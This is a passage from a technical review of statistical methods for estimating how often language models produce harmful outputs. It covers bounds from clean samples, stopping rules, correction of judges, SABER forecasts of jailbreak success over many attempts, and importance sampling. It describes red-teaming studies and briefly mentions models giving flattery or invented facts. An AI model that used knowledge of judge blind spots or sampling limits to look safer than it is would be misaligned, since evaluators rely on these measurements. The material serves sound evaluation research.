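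NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares three ways of computing confidence intervals, using simulated data and the answers of 22 commercial models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The simplest method averages the question scores and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but far too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for a random choice of questions and a fixed benchmark doesn't involve one. A second method uses repeated trials of each question to separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question, and gives a valid interval for either kind of accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy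 but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could therefore correctly conclude that one model is better on GPQA-Diamond and still have no good evidence that it is better at graduate-level science questions in general.

The third method is a generalized linear mixed model. In its basic form it sets

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model + effect of the question,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The abilities are fixed unknowns. The question effects are random draws, usually from a normal distribution whose spread the analyst estimates from the data, and this combination of fixed and random terms makes the model "mixed". Averaging the success probability over the estimated distribution of questions gives generalized accuracy. When the assumptions suited the data, Keller and colleagues obtained estimates similar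 to those of the simpler methods, with narrower intervals.

A mixed model also shows where the variation lies. The language models tested averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on spotting invalid logic. On the table task, results varied more between questions but were more consistent when a model answered the same question repeatedly. In a safety test, this pattern would mean a high r and a short list of bad prompts to fix.

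The method works on safety data only if the data include failures. If there are none, the best-fitting log-odds of failure is minus infinity, and any finite estimate comes from the assumed distribution or a prior. If there are only a few, the estimated number of prompts with high failure rates depends on the tail of the assumed normal distribution, which so few failures can hardly test. NIST's examples have accuracies well away from 0% and 100%, so its finding of narrower intervals is not evidence about failure rates near one in a thousand.

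### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester plans 299 outputs to show that p is below 1%, and one of them is harmful. According to the table of sample sizes, 473 outputs with one failure would also be enough, so the tester draws 174 more, and they are all clean. If p is exactly 1%, the original plan passes 5.0% of the time and the extension adds another 2.6%, so the chance of a false claim is 7.6%. Allowing a further extension to 628 outputs after a second failure raises it to 9.3%. Each bound is correct for a test of that fixed size, but extending the test after a failure gives the tester another chance to pass.

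Trying several analyses on one set of data has the same effect. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) had eleven language models analyse simulated experiments with no real effect. The models saw each result as they revised their analysis over ten rounds. Their nominal 95% intervals excluded zero in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model. Fixing each round's analysis before that round's data arrived reduced the rate to between 5.4% and 7.9%.

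The simplest remedy is to fix the number of outputs and the analysis in advance. The tester can then look at the count during the test, as long as it doesn't affect when the test ends. The tester can also leave the number of outputs open by committing to make no claim after a first failure. The 3/n bound then holds whenever the tester stops, because a false claim requires a run of outputs without failures that is long enough to have at most a 5% chance of occurring. The extra errors in the example came from continuing the test after a failure.

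To carry on after failures without losing the guarantee, a tester needs a confidence sequence. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value at once. The tester may then stop at any point for any reason. One way to build it is with a running score, called an e-value, that works like a bet against a candidate rate. To test whether p is 1% or more, betting that it is really 0.1%:

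1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each harmless output, multiply it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
3. After each harmful output, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
4. Claim that p is below 1% if the score ever reaches 20.

If p is 1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 332 outputs, compared with 299 outputs in the fixed plan. With one failure, it takes 587, compared with 473. Computing such a score for every candidate rate, and keeping the rates whose scores have not reached 20, gives the whole confidence sequence.

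*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out that a method that controls errors at every stopping time cannot beat the best test designed for one fixed sample size, and in practice does worse. The choice of confidence sequence matters even more when the observed rate is near zero. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a simple general-purpose sequence that allots an error rate of δ_n = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²) to each sample size n, so that the total is 5%. Its interval extends √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)) on either side of the observed rate. After 1,000 clean outputs, its upper limit is 9.5%. For the same outputs, an e-value that averages over all alternative rates from 0 to 1 gives an upper limit of 0.99%, and the fixed-size bound is 0.30%.

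Some Bayesian testers see no need to adjust for the stopping rule. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), Bayesian conclusions remain valid under any stopping rule because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. This is true of the posterior as a statement of belief, but it does not limit how often a tester who stops at a favourable moment will make a false claim about a model whose p is 1%. Regulators and customers usually want that error rate limited.

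### Testing many categories

Suppose a model has a harm probability of 1% in each of 20 categories, and a tester draws 299 separate outputs for each. The chance that at least one category shows no harmful outputs is 64%. A developer who advertises that category as below 1% makes a false claim, though the calculation behind it is correct. The same problem arises when a developer tests 20 system prompts or 20 versions of a model and reports the best result.

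The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of claims. With 20 categories, each bound gets an error rate of 0.25%. The chance that any of the 20 bounds is wrong is at most 5%, even if the bounds are correlated because the judge checked the same outputs for every category. The tester can pick out any category afterwards, since the 5% limit covers all 20 bounds at once.

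When a test has no failures, correcting for multiple claims raises the bound only moderately, because the increase grows with the logarithm of the number of claims. The logarithm of 0.0025 is −5.99, so 3/n becomes 6/n, and each category needs 597 outputs without a failure, instead of 299, to get the bound below 1%. For 1,000 categories, the bound would be 9.9/n. The correction raises the bound by a smaller proportion when a test has more failures. In *SafeRestore* (2026), a study of image restoration with two error rates to bound, dropping the correction lowered the largest bound only from 16.7% to 15.7%. The number of claims has to include every category the tester examined, even those left out of the report.

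### Reading per-prompt bounds as joint ones

Fifty clean outputs from one prompt give a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on that prompt's p. If a table lists such a bound for each of 100 prompts, each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so the 95% confidence doesn't apply to the whole table at once, though readers may assume it does. Suppose every prompt has a p of 6%. On average, 4.5 of the 100 will produce 50 clean outputs by luck. A report that lists the clean prompts as "below 5.8%" would be wrong about every prompt on the list, and there is a 99% chance that at least one prompt would be listed.

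Prompts that show no failures in a short test often fail in a longer one. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each on two small models. On one model, 4,923 prompts showed no failures, but 790 of those failed at least once in a separate test of 150 runs. Five outputs without a failure only bound the failure probability p below 45% at 95% confidence.

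Claiming that each prompt on a list is safe also requires dividing the error rate among the bounds. With 100 prompts, a total error rate of 5% leaves 0.05% for each bound, and the upper bound on p from 50 clean outputs rises from 5.8% to 14.1%. Bringing it back down to 5.8% takes 127 clean outputs per prompt.

A claim about the worst prompt needs no such correction. The largest of the 100 uncorrected bounds is a valid 95% bound on the largest of the 100 harm probabilities. It can be too low only if the worst prompt's bound is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. If all 5,000 outputs are clean, the tester can say with 95% confidence that none of these 100 prompts has a p above 5.8%. The same reasoning applies to the worst of 20 categories.

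## Checking and correcting the judge

If a judge flags none of 299 outputs, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the judge would flag fewer than 1% of such outputs. If the judge misses half of all harmful outputs, the same test shows only that fewer than 2% are harmful. To bound the share of harmful outputs, the tester has to measure the judge's mistakes against a reference, usually the verdicts of people who apply a written definition of harm to the outputs.

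### From flags to harm

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If a share θ of all outputs is harmful, the judge flags a share

f = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

The first term is the harm it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

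The denominator is close to 1 for a good judge. As it shrinks, it magnifies any error in f or in the FPR.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compares its judge with human readers on 500 outputs. The readers found 186 harmful, and the judge flagged 183 of these, for a TPR of 98%. It also flagged 43 of the 314 harmless ones, for an FPR of 14%. In all 43, the model refused and then added related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention. At this FPR, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a measured attack success rate of about 14%.

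The paper treats its reported rates as upper bounds because the judge errs mostly towards flagging. On average, the flagged rate exceeds the true rate θ whenever θ is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). That limit is about 89% here, so the claim is reasonable if the judge's error rates are similar for every model in the study. In contrast, three judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, one of them by as much as twenty to one.

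### Harm that is rarer than the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5% checks 100,000 outputs, of which 0.1% are harmful. The judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The flagged rate is 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flags are false.

A tester who knew the TPR and FPR exactly could recover the true rate: (0.5895 − 0.5) / (90 − 0.5) = 0.1%. In practice the tester has to estimate the FPR, say by running the judge on 1,000 outputs that people have labelled harmless. On average the judge will wrongly flag five of them. With five false alarms the corrected rate is 0.10%, and with four it is 0.21%. With six or more, which happens 38% of the time, it is below zero. After five false alarms, the 95% interval for the FPR runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, which is compatible with any true harm rate from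 zero to 0.48%. Narrowing the margin of error to half the true rate would take about 100,000 hand-labelled harmless outputs, as many as the judge itself labelled.

A looser claim doesn't require the FPR. Since f is at least TPR × θ, the true rate θ is at most f / TPR. False alarms raise f, so they can only loosen this bound. Suppose the judge caught 90 of 100 known harmful outputs, and the tester splits the 5% error rate equally between the bounds on f and the TPR. Then f is at most 0.64%, the TPR is at least 82%, and the harm rate is below 0.78% with 95% confidence.

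When the judge flags no outputs, the only errors it can have made are missed harmful outputs. If its TPR is known to be 90%, a claim that the harm rate is below 1% requires 332 unflagged outputs, instead of 299 with a perfect judge. If the TPR is known to be 50%, the claim requires 598.

### False alarms over many samples

In an at-least-one-in-N rate, a single false alarm by the judge makes the whole prompt count as a failure. With a false positive rate (FPR) of one in 10,000 and 10,000 samples per prompt, a model that never produced anything harmful would appear to fail on 63% of prompts (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Half that FPR would give 39% and double would give 86%, so correcting the result would require knowing a tiny FPR very precisely. Angell and colleagues used one automatic judge in their 10,000-sample experiment, and an FPR of two in 100,000 would be enough to explain Olmo-3-7B's entire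 17.9% rate.

Long conversations cause the same problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) counted a whole conversation as positive if any message triggered a classifier, and adjusted the scores because longer conversations give the classifier more chances to trigger falsely.

A flag is more likely to be false if it took many attempts to get. The share of a prompt's flags that are false is FPR × (1 − θ) / f. With an FPR of one in 10,000, that share is about 0.04% for a prompt flagged on one in five samples, but 50% for a prompt flagged on one in 5,000. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relationship for automatic checkers of mathematics answers. When experts rechecked answers that had passed, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts the model had needed.

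*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran adversarial tests on four open models, using 100 harmful requests and five methods, one of which drew up to 10,000 outputs per request. One automatic judge screened the outputs, and people then read 6,642 of those it flagged. They found that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful and the rest were false flags. In one comparison, the method that relied on heavy sampling had the highest success rate before the correction for false flags and the lowest after it.

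The study also reports that four other judges did little better than chance. They were tested on outputs that the screening judge had already flagged, half of them harmful, so the result doesn't show how accurate they are on ordinary outputs. Nobody read the unflagged outputs, so the share of harmful outputs that the screening judge missed is also unknown.

### Reading the flagged outputs

*Coin Flip* corrects an attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of the judge's flags that people confirm. This is right when each failed prompt has one flag. A prompt with several flags is more likely to have produced real harm. If 22% of flags are correct and the mistakes are independent, at least one flag is correct 71% of the time with five flags and 92% with ten. But the mistakes are often not independent, because a judge may misread the same kind of reply every time.

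Reading the outputs avoids that assumption. A reader goes through each prompt's flagged outputs until they find a harmful one, and counts the prompt as a failure only if they do. The only false alarms left in the at-least-one rate are the reader's own. The rate can still be too low, because the judge may have missed every harmful output for some prompts. Adding more judges is a poor substitute for reading, because judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

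To estimate the average harm rate, the tester also needs to read some unflagged outputs. In the example with 100,000 outputs, the tester reads all 590 flagged ones and confirms that 90 are harmful, which is 0.09% of the batch. If the tester then reads 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and finds none harmful, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the unflagged outputs are harmful, which puts the harm rate in the batch between 0.09% and 0.19%. If the tester instead read 3,590 outputs chosen at random from the whole batch, they would find three or four harmful ones on average, and finding four would give an upper bound of 0.25%.

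Each harmful output among the 3,000 would stand for about 33 in the batch, so wrongly labelling one output as harmful would raise the estimate by a third. A second person should check every output labelled harmful in this sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) extends this design to continuous risk scores. It samples high-risk posts more often for labelling and weights each label by one over the post's chance of selection. The risk score determines only this chance and doesn't affect the label. If the chances of selection are too uneven, a few heavily weighted labels dominate the estimate. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which also uses a model's predictions to guide labelling, reports that its intervals failed to contain the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events.

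Choosing a sample by verdict also distorts the judge's measured error rates. If the tester read the 590 flagged outputs and 590 unflagged ones, the judge would have flagged about 500 of the 1,090 harmless outputs in the sample, an apparent FPR of 46% when the real one is 0.5%. This is why *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports its judge's precision rather than its accuracy on such a sample. The 500 outputs in *SARSteer* were also a stratified sample, so its 14% may not be the FPR on the full test.

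### Judges that err more on one system than another

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful outputs half the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet the first gets an attack success rate of 0.46 and the second 0.60. These numbers imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second:

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
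0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The judge makes the same number of mistakes on both systems, but a larger share of its mistakes on the second system are false alarms. Applying the correction with each system's own rates gives 0.5 for both.

A judge's accuracy can vary with the model, the attack method and the subject matter. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy on plain harmful requests was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% for those of a larger Gemma model. Some attack methods add nonsense text to the prompt, which may produce garbled replies that a judge wrongly flags as harmful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges worse at spotting unsafe advice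 in regulated fields such as finance than at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

### Calibration sets and corrected intervals

A corrected rate needs an interval that allows for uncertainty in the TPR and FPR as well as in f. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first posted in November 2025, adapt a method from disease screening. They describe it for correct and incorrect answers. For harmful and harmless outputs, the steps are:

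1. Run the judge on n test outputs and record the share f that it flags.
2. Have people label a separate calibration set, with m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless outputs, and run the same judge on it to estimate the TPR and FPR.
3. Compute the corrected estimate θ = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).
4. Estimate its variance as

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, with slight adjustments to the counts to improve coverage in small samples.

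In the rare-harm example, with 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful calibration outputs, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points, which is 2.5 times the true harm rate. Uncertainty in the FPR accounts for 99% of the variance, so judging more test outputs would hardly help. The adjustments can make the estimate worse here. One of them adds a flagged and an unflagged output to each calibration group, which raises the estimated FPR from 0.5% to 0.6%, a shift as large as the true harm rate.

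Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the labels between the two groups. They start with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind, then aim for

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/f − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − TPR)).

In the example, the rule gives 38 harmless outputs for each harmful one. It uses the flagged rate in place of the true rate, which is a poor approximation when most flags are false. Minimising the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 235.

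In the paper's simulations, the judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, with 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs. The simulations covered 21 true rates from 0 to 100%, with 10,000 repetitions of each. At all but a few of these rates, intervals around the raw judge score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every rate. The paper's allocation rule also produced shorter intervals than an equal split. The smallest true rate above zero was 5%, so these results don't show how the method performs on harm rates near 0.1%.

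A modest calibration set can be enough for a looser claim. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns a claim about harm into a limit on the flagged rate. In the rare-harm example, the test of whether harm is below 1% starts from the flagged rate expected at exactly 1% harm, which is 0.5% + 89.5% × 1%, or about 1.4%. Subtracting a margin for the uncertainty in f, the TPR and the FPR leaves a limit of 1.02%. The observed rate of 0.59% is below this limit, so the claim succeeds. For a claim that harm is below 0.2%, the limit is 0.31%, which is lower than the 0.5% FPR, so even a perfectly safe model would normally fail. Because the test relies on normal approximations, the paper suggests Clopper-Pearson bounds for rare failures.

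Human labels might give a more precise estimate if they are used to measure the rate of harmful outputs directly, instead of to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which correcting the judge gives a lower variance than labelling test outputs directly. If a judge is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs, correcting it gives a lower variance only when the true rate of harmful outputs is above about 1%. They also tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of model answers, and none was accurate enough to beat direct labelling.

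### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels differently. People label a random sample of the test outputs, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the flagged rate:

θ = f − average of (judge's label − human label),

with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the judge flags 0.59% of all outputs, and flags 0.49 percentage points more than people do in the labelled sample, the estimate is 0.10%. The method doesn't need separate estimates of the TPR and FPR. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight that depends on how closely its labels track the human ones, so a poor judge has little influence.

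Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than the TPR/FPR correction for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, provided the calibration set is a random sample. They tested both methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the comparisons for calibration. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about 90% of the time. Those from the TPR/FPR correction were 76 to 96 points wide.

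Neither method does much for rare harm with a judge like the one in the example. The variance formulas give these standard errors for 3,590 human labels, 100,000 judged outputs and a true rate of 0.1%:

| Use of the 3,590 human labels | Standard error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Estimate TPR and FPR from 90 harmful and 3,500 harmless outputs | 0.14 |
| Basic PPI on a random sample | 0.12 |
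| Label a random sample and ignore the judge | 0.053 |
| PPI++ on a random sample | 0.049 |
| Read all 590 flagged outputs and 3,000 unflagged ones | 0.021 |

Basic PPI does worse than ignoring the judge because most flags are noise. PPI++ gives the judge a weight of only about 0.15 and gains little from it. Reading every flagged output removes that noise. With so few harmful outputs, the standard errors are useful for comparing designs, but the bound should come from an exact method.

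### When the calibration set doesn't match the test

PPI is biased if the share of harmful outputs differs between the calibration set and the test. Suppose the tester fills half the calibration set with harmful examples to have enough of them. In the rare-harm example, the judge then flags 45.25% of the set and people label 50% harmful, so PPI adds 4.75 points to the judge's flagged rate on the test and estimates 5.3% harm instead of the true 0.1%. Weighting the labels can correct this if the tester knows each output's chance of selection. The TPR/FPR correction isn't affected, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference between the two methods in simulations with a true rate of 50% in the test and between 25% and 75% in the calibration set.

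Calibrating a judge once and reusing the result for every model can fail badly, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw labels made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with a shared calibration set increased this apparent gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49), so the correction made a wrong conclusion look more certain. The judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 9 points on Gemma's answers, compared with 38 on Qwen's, and dividing by such small differences magnifies any mismatch in calibration.

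Separate calibration for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, by 15 points, though its interval of 6 to 24 points still excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap between TPR and FPR on each model's outputs before using a shared calibration set. Similar gaps don't guarantee a sound comparison. On mathematics questions, the gaps were not clearly different and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still produced a significant difference.

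## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, 10,000 sampled outputs will contain no harmful ones 99% of the time, and counting failures will then give an estimate of zero. A tester can instead extrapolate from failures that are common enough to observe, or make harmful outputs more frequent in the sample and correct the estimate for the change. Both methods can produce useful estimates from few samples, but they can also be wrong by a factor of ten without any sign the tester can see.

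### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Counting an at-least-one-in-N rate directly takes at least N outputs per prompt. To estimate the rate for larger N than the test sampled, Feng and colleagues propose SABER, a statistical model. It assumes that the per-prompt harm probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that attempts on the same prompt are independent.

Call a prompt unbroken if no attempt on it has succeeded so far. After N attempts, the prompts still unbroken are mostly those with a p below about 1/N. In a beta distribution, the share of prompts below a small value is roughly proportional to that value raised to the power a. The unbroken share therefore falls roughly as N^(−a), so ten times as many attempts multiply it by 10^(−a). The estimator that worked best in most of the researchers' tests takes the rate observed at n attempts as its anchor:

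R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^a.

To use it, the tester makes n attempts on every prompt, counts the successes for each, and finds the a and b that make those counts most probable. Suppose 30% of prompts break within 100 attempts and a is 0.4. At 1,000 attempts, the unbroken share is 70% × 0.1^0.4, or 28%, so the forecast is that 72% of prompts will break. If every prompt had the same p, the unbroken share would be 0.7^10, or 3%, and the forecast would be 97%.

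A larger a means that risk grows faster with more attempts. One passage in the paper reverses this, but the formula is clear. The difference in a explains why small random changes to the text overtook the specially trained attack model on GPT-4.1-mini. With one of the two judges, the fitted a was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for the trained model.

The power law is an approximation that needs n to be large compared with b. In the example, a = 0.4 and 30% of prompts are broken at 100 attempts, which gives a beta distribution with b of about 70, too close to 100 for the approximation to be accurate. The exact forecast from that distribution for 1,000 attempts is 66.5%, while the power law gives 72%. Feng and colleagues remove this gap by adding b + (a − 1)/2 to each number of attempts in the formula. They recommend the correction for small N or large b, but applying it in every case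 does no harm.

SABER was tested on 12 set-ups, which combined three attack methods, two models and two judges. Every set-up used the same 159 harmful requests. Each request was attempted 10,000 times to establish the true rates, and SABER then forecast the rate at 1,000 attempts from random subsets of 100. Its forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, missed by 12.04 points because it treats every request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but its abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results table.

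In half of the set-ups the true rate was above 97%, which left little room for error. In the other six, SABER's forecasts were off by 2.5 points on average, compared with 17.3 for the simpler method. Nine of the 12 SABER forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the errors tend to understate the risk. The worst forecast was 82.5% for a true rate of 88.6%, which overstates the number of requests on which the attack fails by about half.

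The method can also predict how many attempts an attacker needs. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that attacks would succeed on 95% of requests within 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three of the set-ups. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. If a tester can choose the number of prompts, Feng and colleagues' simulations suggest using many prompts with few attempts each. With 10,000 outputs in total, about 1,000 prompts with 10 attempts each gave the most precise estimate of a.

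### When the beta shape is wrong

A test with n attempts per prompt contains little information about prompts with a p far below 1/n, but a forecast for a much larger N depends on those prompts. In the example, the matching beta distribution puts about 38% of prompts below p = 0.1%. If these prompts in fact never failed, the share broken at 100 attempts would be 29% instead of 30%, a difference of one or two requests out of 159, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast would be too high for more attempts, at 66.5% for 1,000 attempts when the true rate is 58%, and about 95% for 100,000 attempts when the true rate is 62%.

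The forecast is too high here, but it would be too low if many of the unbroken prompts had a p just below 1/n, because those prompts would break sooner than the beta model predicts.

Feng and colleagues describe an extension with an extra parameter for the share of prompts that never fail. This is sensible for a service with hard filters, but the data provide little information about that share either. The beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit checks in 9 of the 12 set-ups. Such checks compare the fitted distribution with observed counts, so they can't test the part of it that produces no successes. Their proposed confidence interval for the anchored forecast allows for uncertainty in a, but treats the beta shape and the observed R(n) as exact. They checked forecasts only up to 1,000 attempts, so a forecast for a million attempts has no comparable evidence to support it.

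### The worst of many prompts

Testers can also extrapolate across prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts may contain no very dangerous prompt even if a day's traffic of a million contains several. Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the largest p in a set of prompts, for a much larger set.

Failures too rare to appear in the test can be estimated with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics developed for questions such as how high a flood to expect in a thousand years. Its central theorem describes the largest of many independent draws from the same distribution. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as the number of draws grows, that shape belongs to one of three families, named after Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. A forecaster therefore needs to know only how the upper tail of the original distribution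 behaves.

Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises (the Gumbel family), so the logarithm of that share is linear in the score. They fit a line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

Each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies log p by the same constant. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p above 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has a p above 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line shrinks it by a third again for each further tenfold increase, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a p above 0.2%, one in 100,000 above 1.7%, and one in a million above 6.5%.

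The forecast assumes that the most dangerous prompts in a million are of the same kind as the most dangerous in a thousand. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 has an unusual format that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 prompts will miss that format 98% of the time, and the straight line may still fit the test's ten highest scores perfectly. The theorem describes a limit, so a tester can't use it to determine whether 1,000 prompts are close to that limit.

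The method also requires measuring p down to 10^-6 for every prompt in the test, which would take billions of sampled outputs. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by directly computing the probability of one fixed harmful text per prompt. Angell and colleagues point out that this probability is only a proxy for p, and suggest that their direct estimates of p could replace it.

They also made a forecast for unseen prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a p no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

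1 − F(τ)^n.

They present this as an application of extreme value theory, but they take F from the test prompts instead of using the theory's limiting distributions. For 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings each, estimates from 30% of the rewordings reliably predicted the worst cases among the other 70%.

That result shows that the method can predict new wordings of familiar requests, but it is little evidence about new requests, because nearly every request had rewordings on both sides of the split. Taking F from the test also makes the forecast zero for any threshold above the highest p observed. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 exceeds τ. A test of about 2,300 prompts, the size Angell and colleagues used, will contain no such prompt 79% of the time. The forecast will then be 0% for any number of new prompts, although the true chance that at least one of 10,000 new prompts exceeds τ is 63%.

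### Sampling from a version of the model that fails more often

If harmful outputs are too rare to observe, the tester can sample from an altered version of the model that produces them more often, and then correct for the alteration. Statisticians call the method importance sampling and the altered version the proposal.

Let P(y | x) be the original model's probability for a text y, Q(y | x) the proposal's probability for the same text, and h(y) equal to 1 if the judge labels y harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q changes nothing:

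p = Σ P(y | x) h(y) = Σ Q(y | x) × [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] × h(y).

The last expression is an average over outputs drawn from Q. So the tester draws k outputs from Q, gives each harmful one the weight P/Q and each harmless one zero, and averages these values. P and Q are each a product of token probabilities, so the tester needs those probabilities for both versions of the model. In practice, only the developer can use this method unless the model's weights are public.

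For example, suppose a prompt's probability p of producing a harmful output is 0.01%, and the proposal produces harmful outputs 20% of the time, in the same relative proportions. Each harmful output then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 draws will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.01%. Its standard error is about 9% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million outputs for the same precision, and a plain sample of 500 would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful outputs.

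Real proposals match the harmful outputs less closely, so the reduction in samples is smaller. Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five small models as in their 10,000-sample experiment. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.01%. On two of the models, they also estimated how often the model responded to leading but harmless questions with flattery or invented facts. The method improved on plain sampling more for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

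A separate check supports these estimates. For each request in a subset of 100, Angell and colleagues picked the rewording with the highest estimated p and drew 100 plain outputs from the original model. On Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of these rewordings produced at least one harmful output, compared with 11% of the original wordings. On Phi-4, the shares were 31% and 5%.

Plain sampling can confirm an estimate only where it finds failures. One harmful output in 10,000 samples gives a 95% interval of 0.00025% to 0.056% for the failure rate, so even the reference values near 0.01% are rough. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller estimates, down to 5 × 10^-12 for one request on Phi-4, which none of their sampling experiments could verify. An estimate that small also requires a judge that almost never flags a refusal as harmful, because the weights correct for the altered sampling but not for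 the judge's errors.

### Harmful outputs the proposal never reaches

The estimate is right on average if Q gives some probability to every harmful text that P can produce. This condition is easy to satisfy in theory, but it offers almost no protection against a bad estimate.

Suppose the harmful outputs for the same prompt, where p is 0.01%, come in two forms: form A, with a probability of 0.001%, and form B, with a probability of 0.009%. The proposal produces form A 20% of the time and form B once in 100 million draws. With 500 draws, the tester sees about 100 examples of form A, each with a weight of 0.00005, and estimates p as 0.001%, a tenth of its true value. In about one in 200,000 such tests, form B turns up with a weight of 9,000 and the estimate is 18, which is impossible for a probability. The average estimate over all possible tests is exactly 0.01%.

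Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They show that the variance of the estimate, relative to p², is

[(1 − r) + D] / (r × k),

where r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful and D measures how far the proposal distorts the proportions among harmful outputs. A tester who looks only at r will favour a proposal that fails often. In the example r is 20% in both cases, but D is zero in the first and about 16 million in the second. The second proposal's standard error is about 90 times that of plain sampling with the same number of outputs.

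The tester cannot determine D from the sample. A common check is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which gives the number of equally weighted outputs that would be as informative. In the bad example, every observed harmful output has the same weight, so the effective sample size is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues use this measure to tune their proposals but warn that it can stay high while the proposal misses whole groups of harmful outputs. The missed outputs have the largest weights and are the least likely to appear in the sample.

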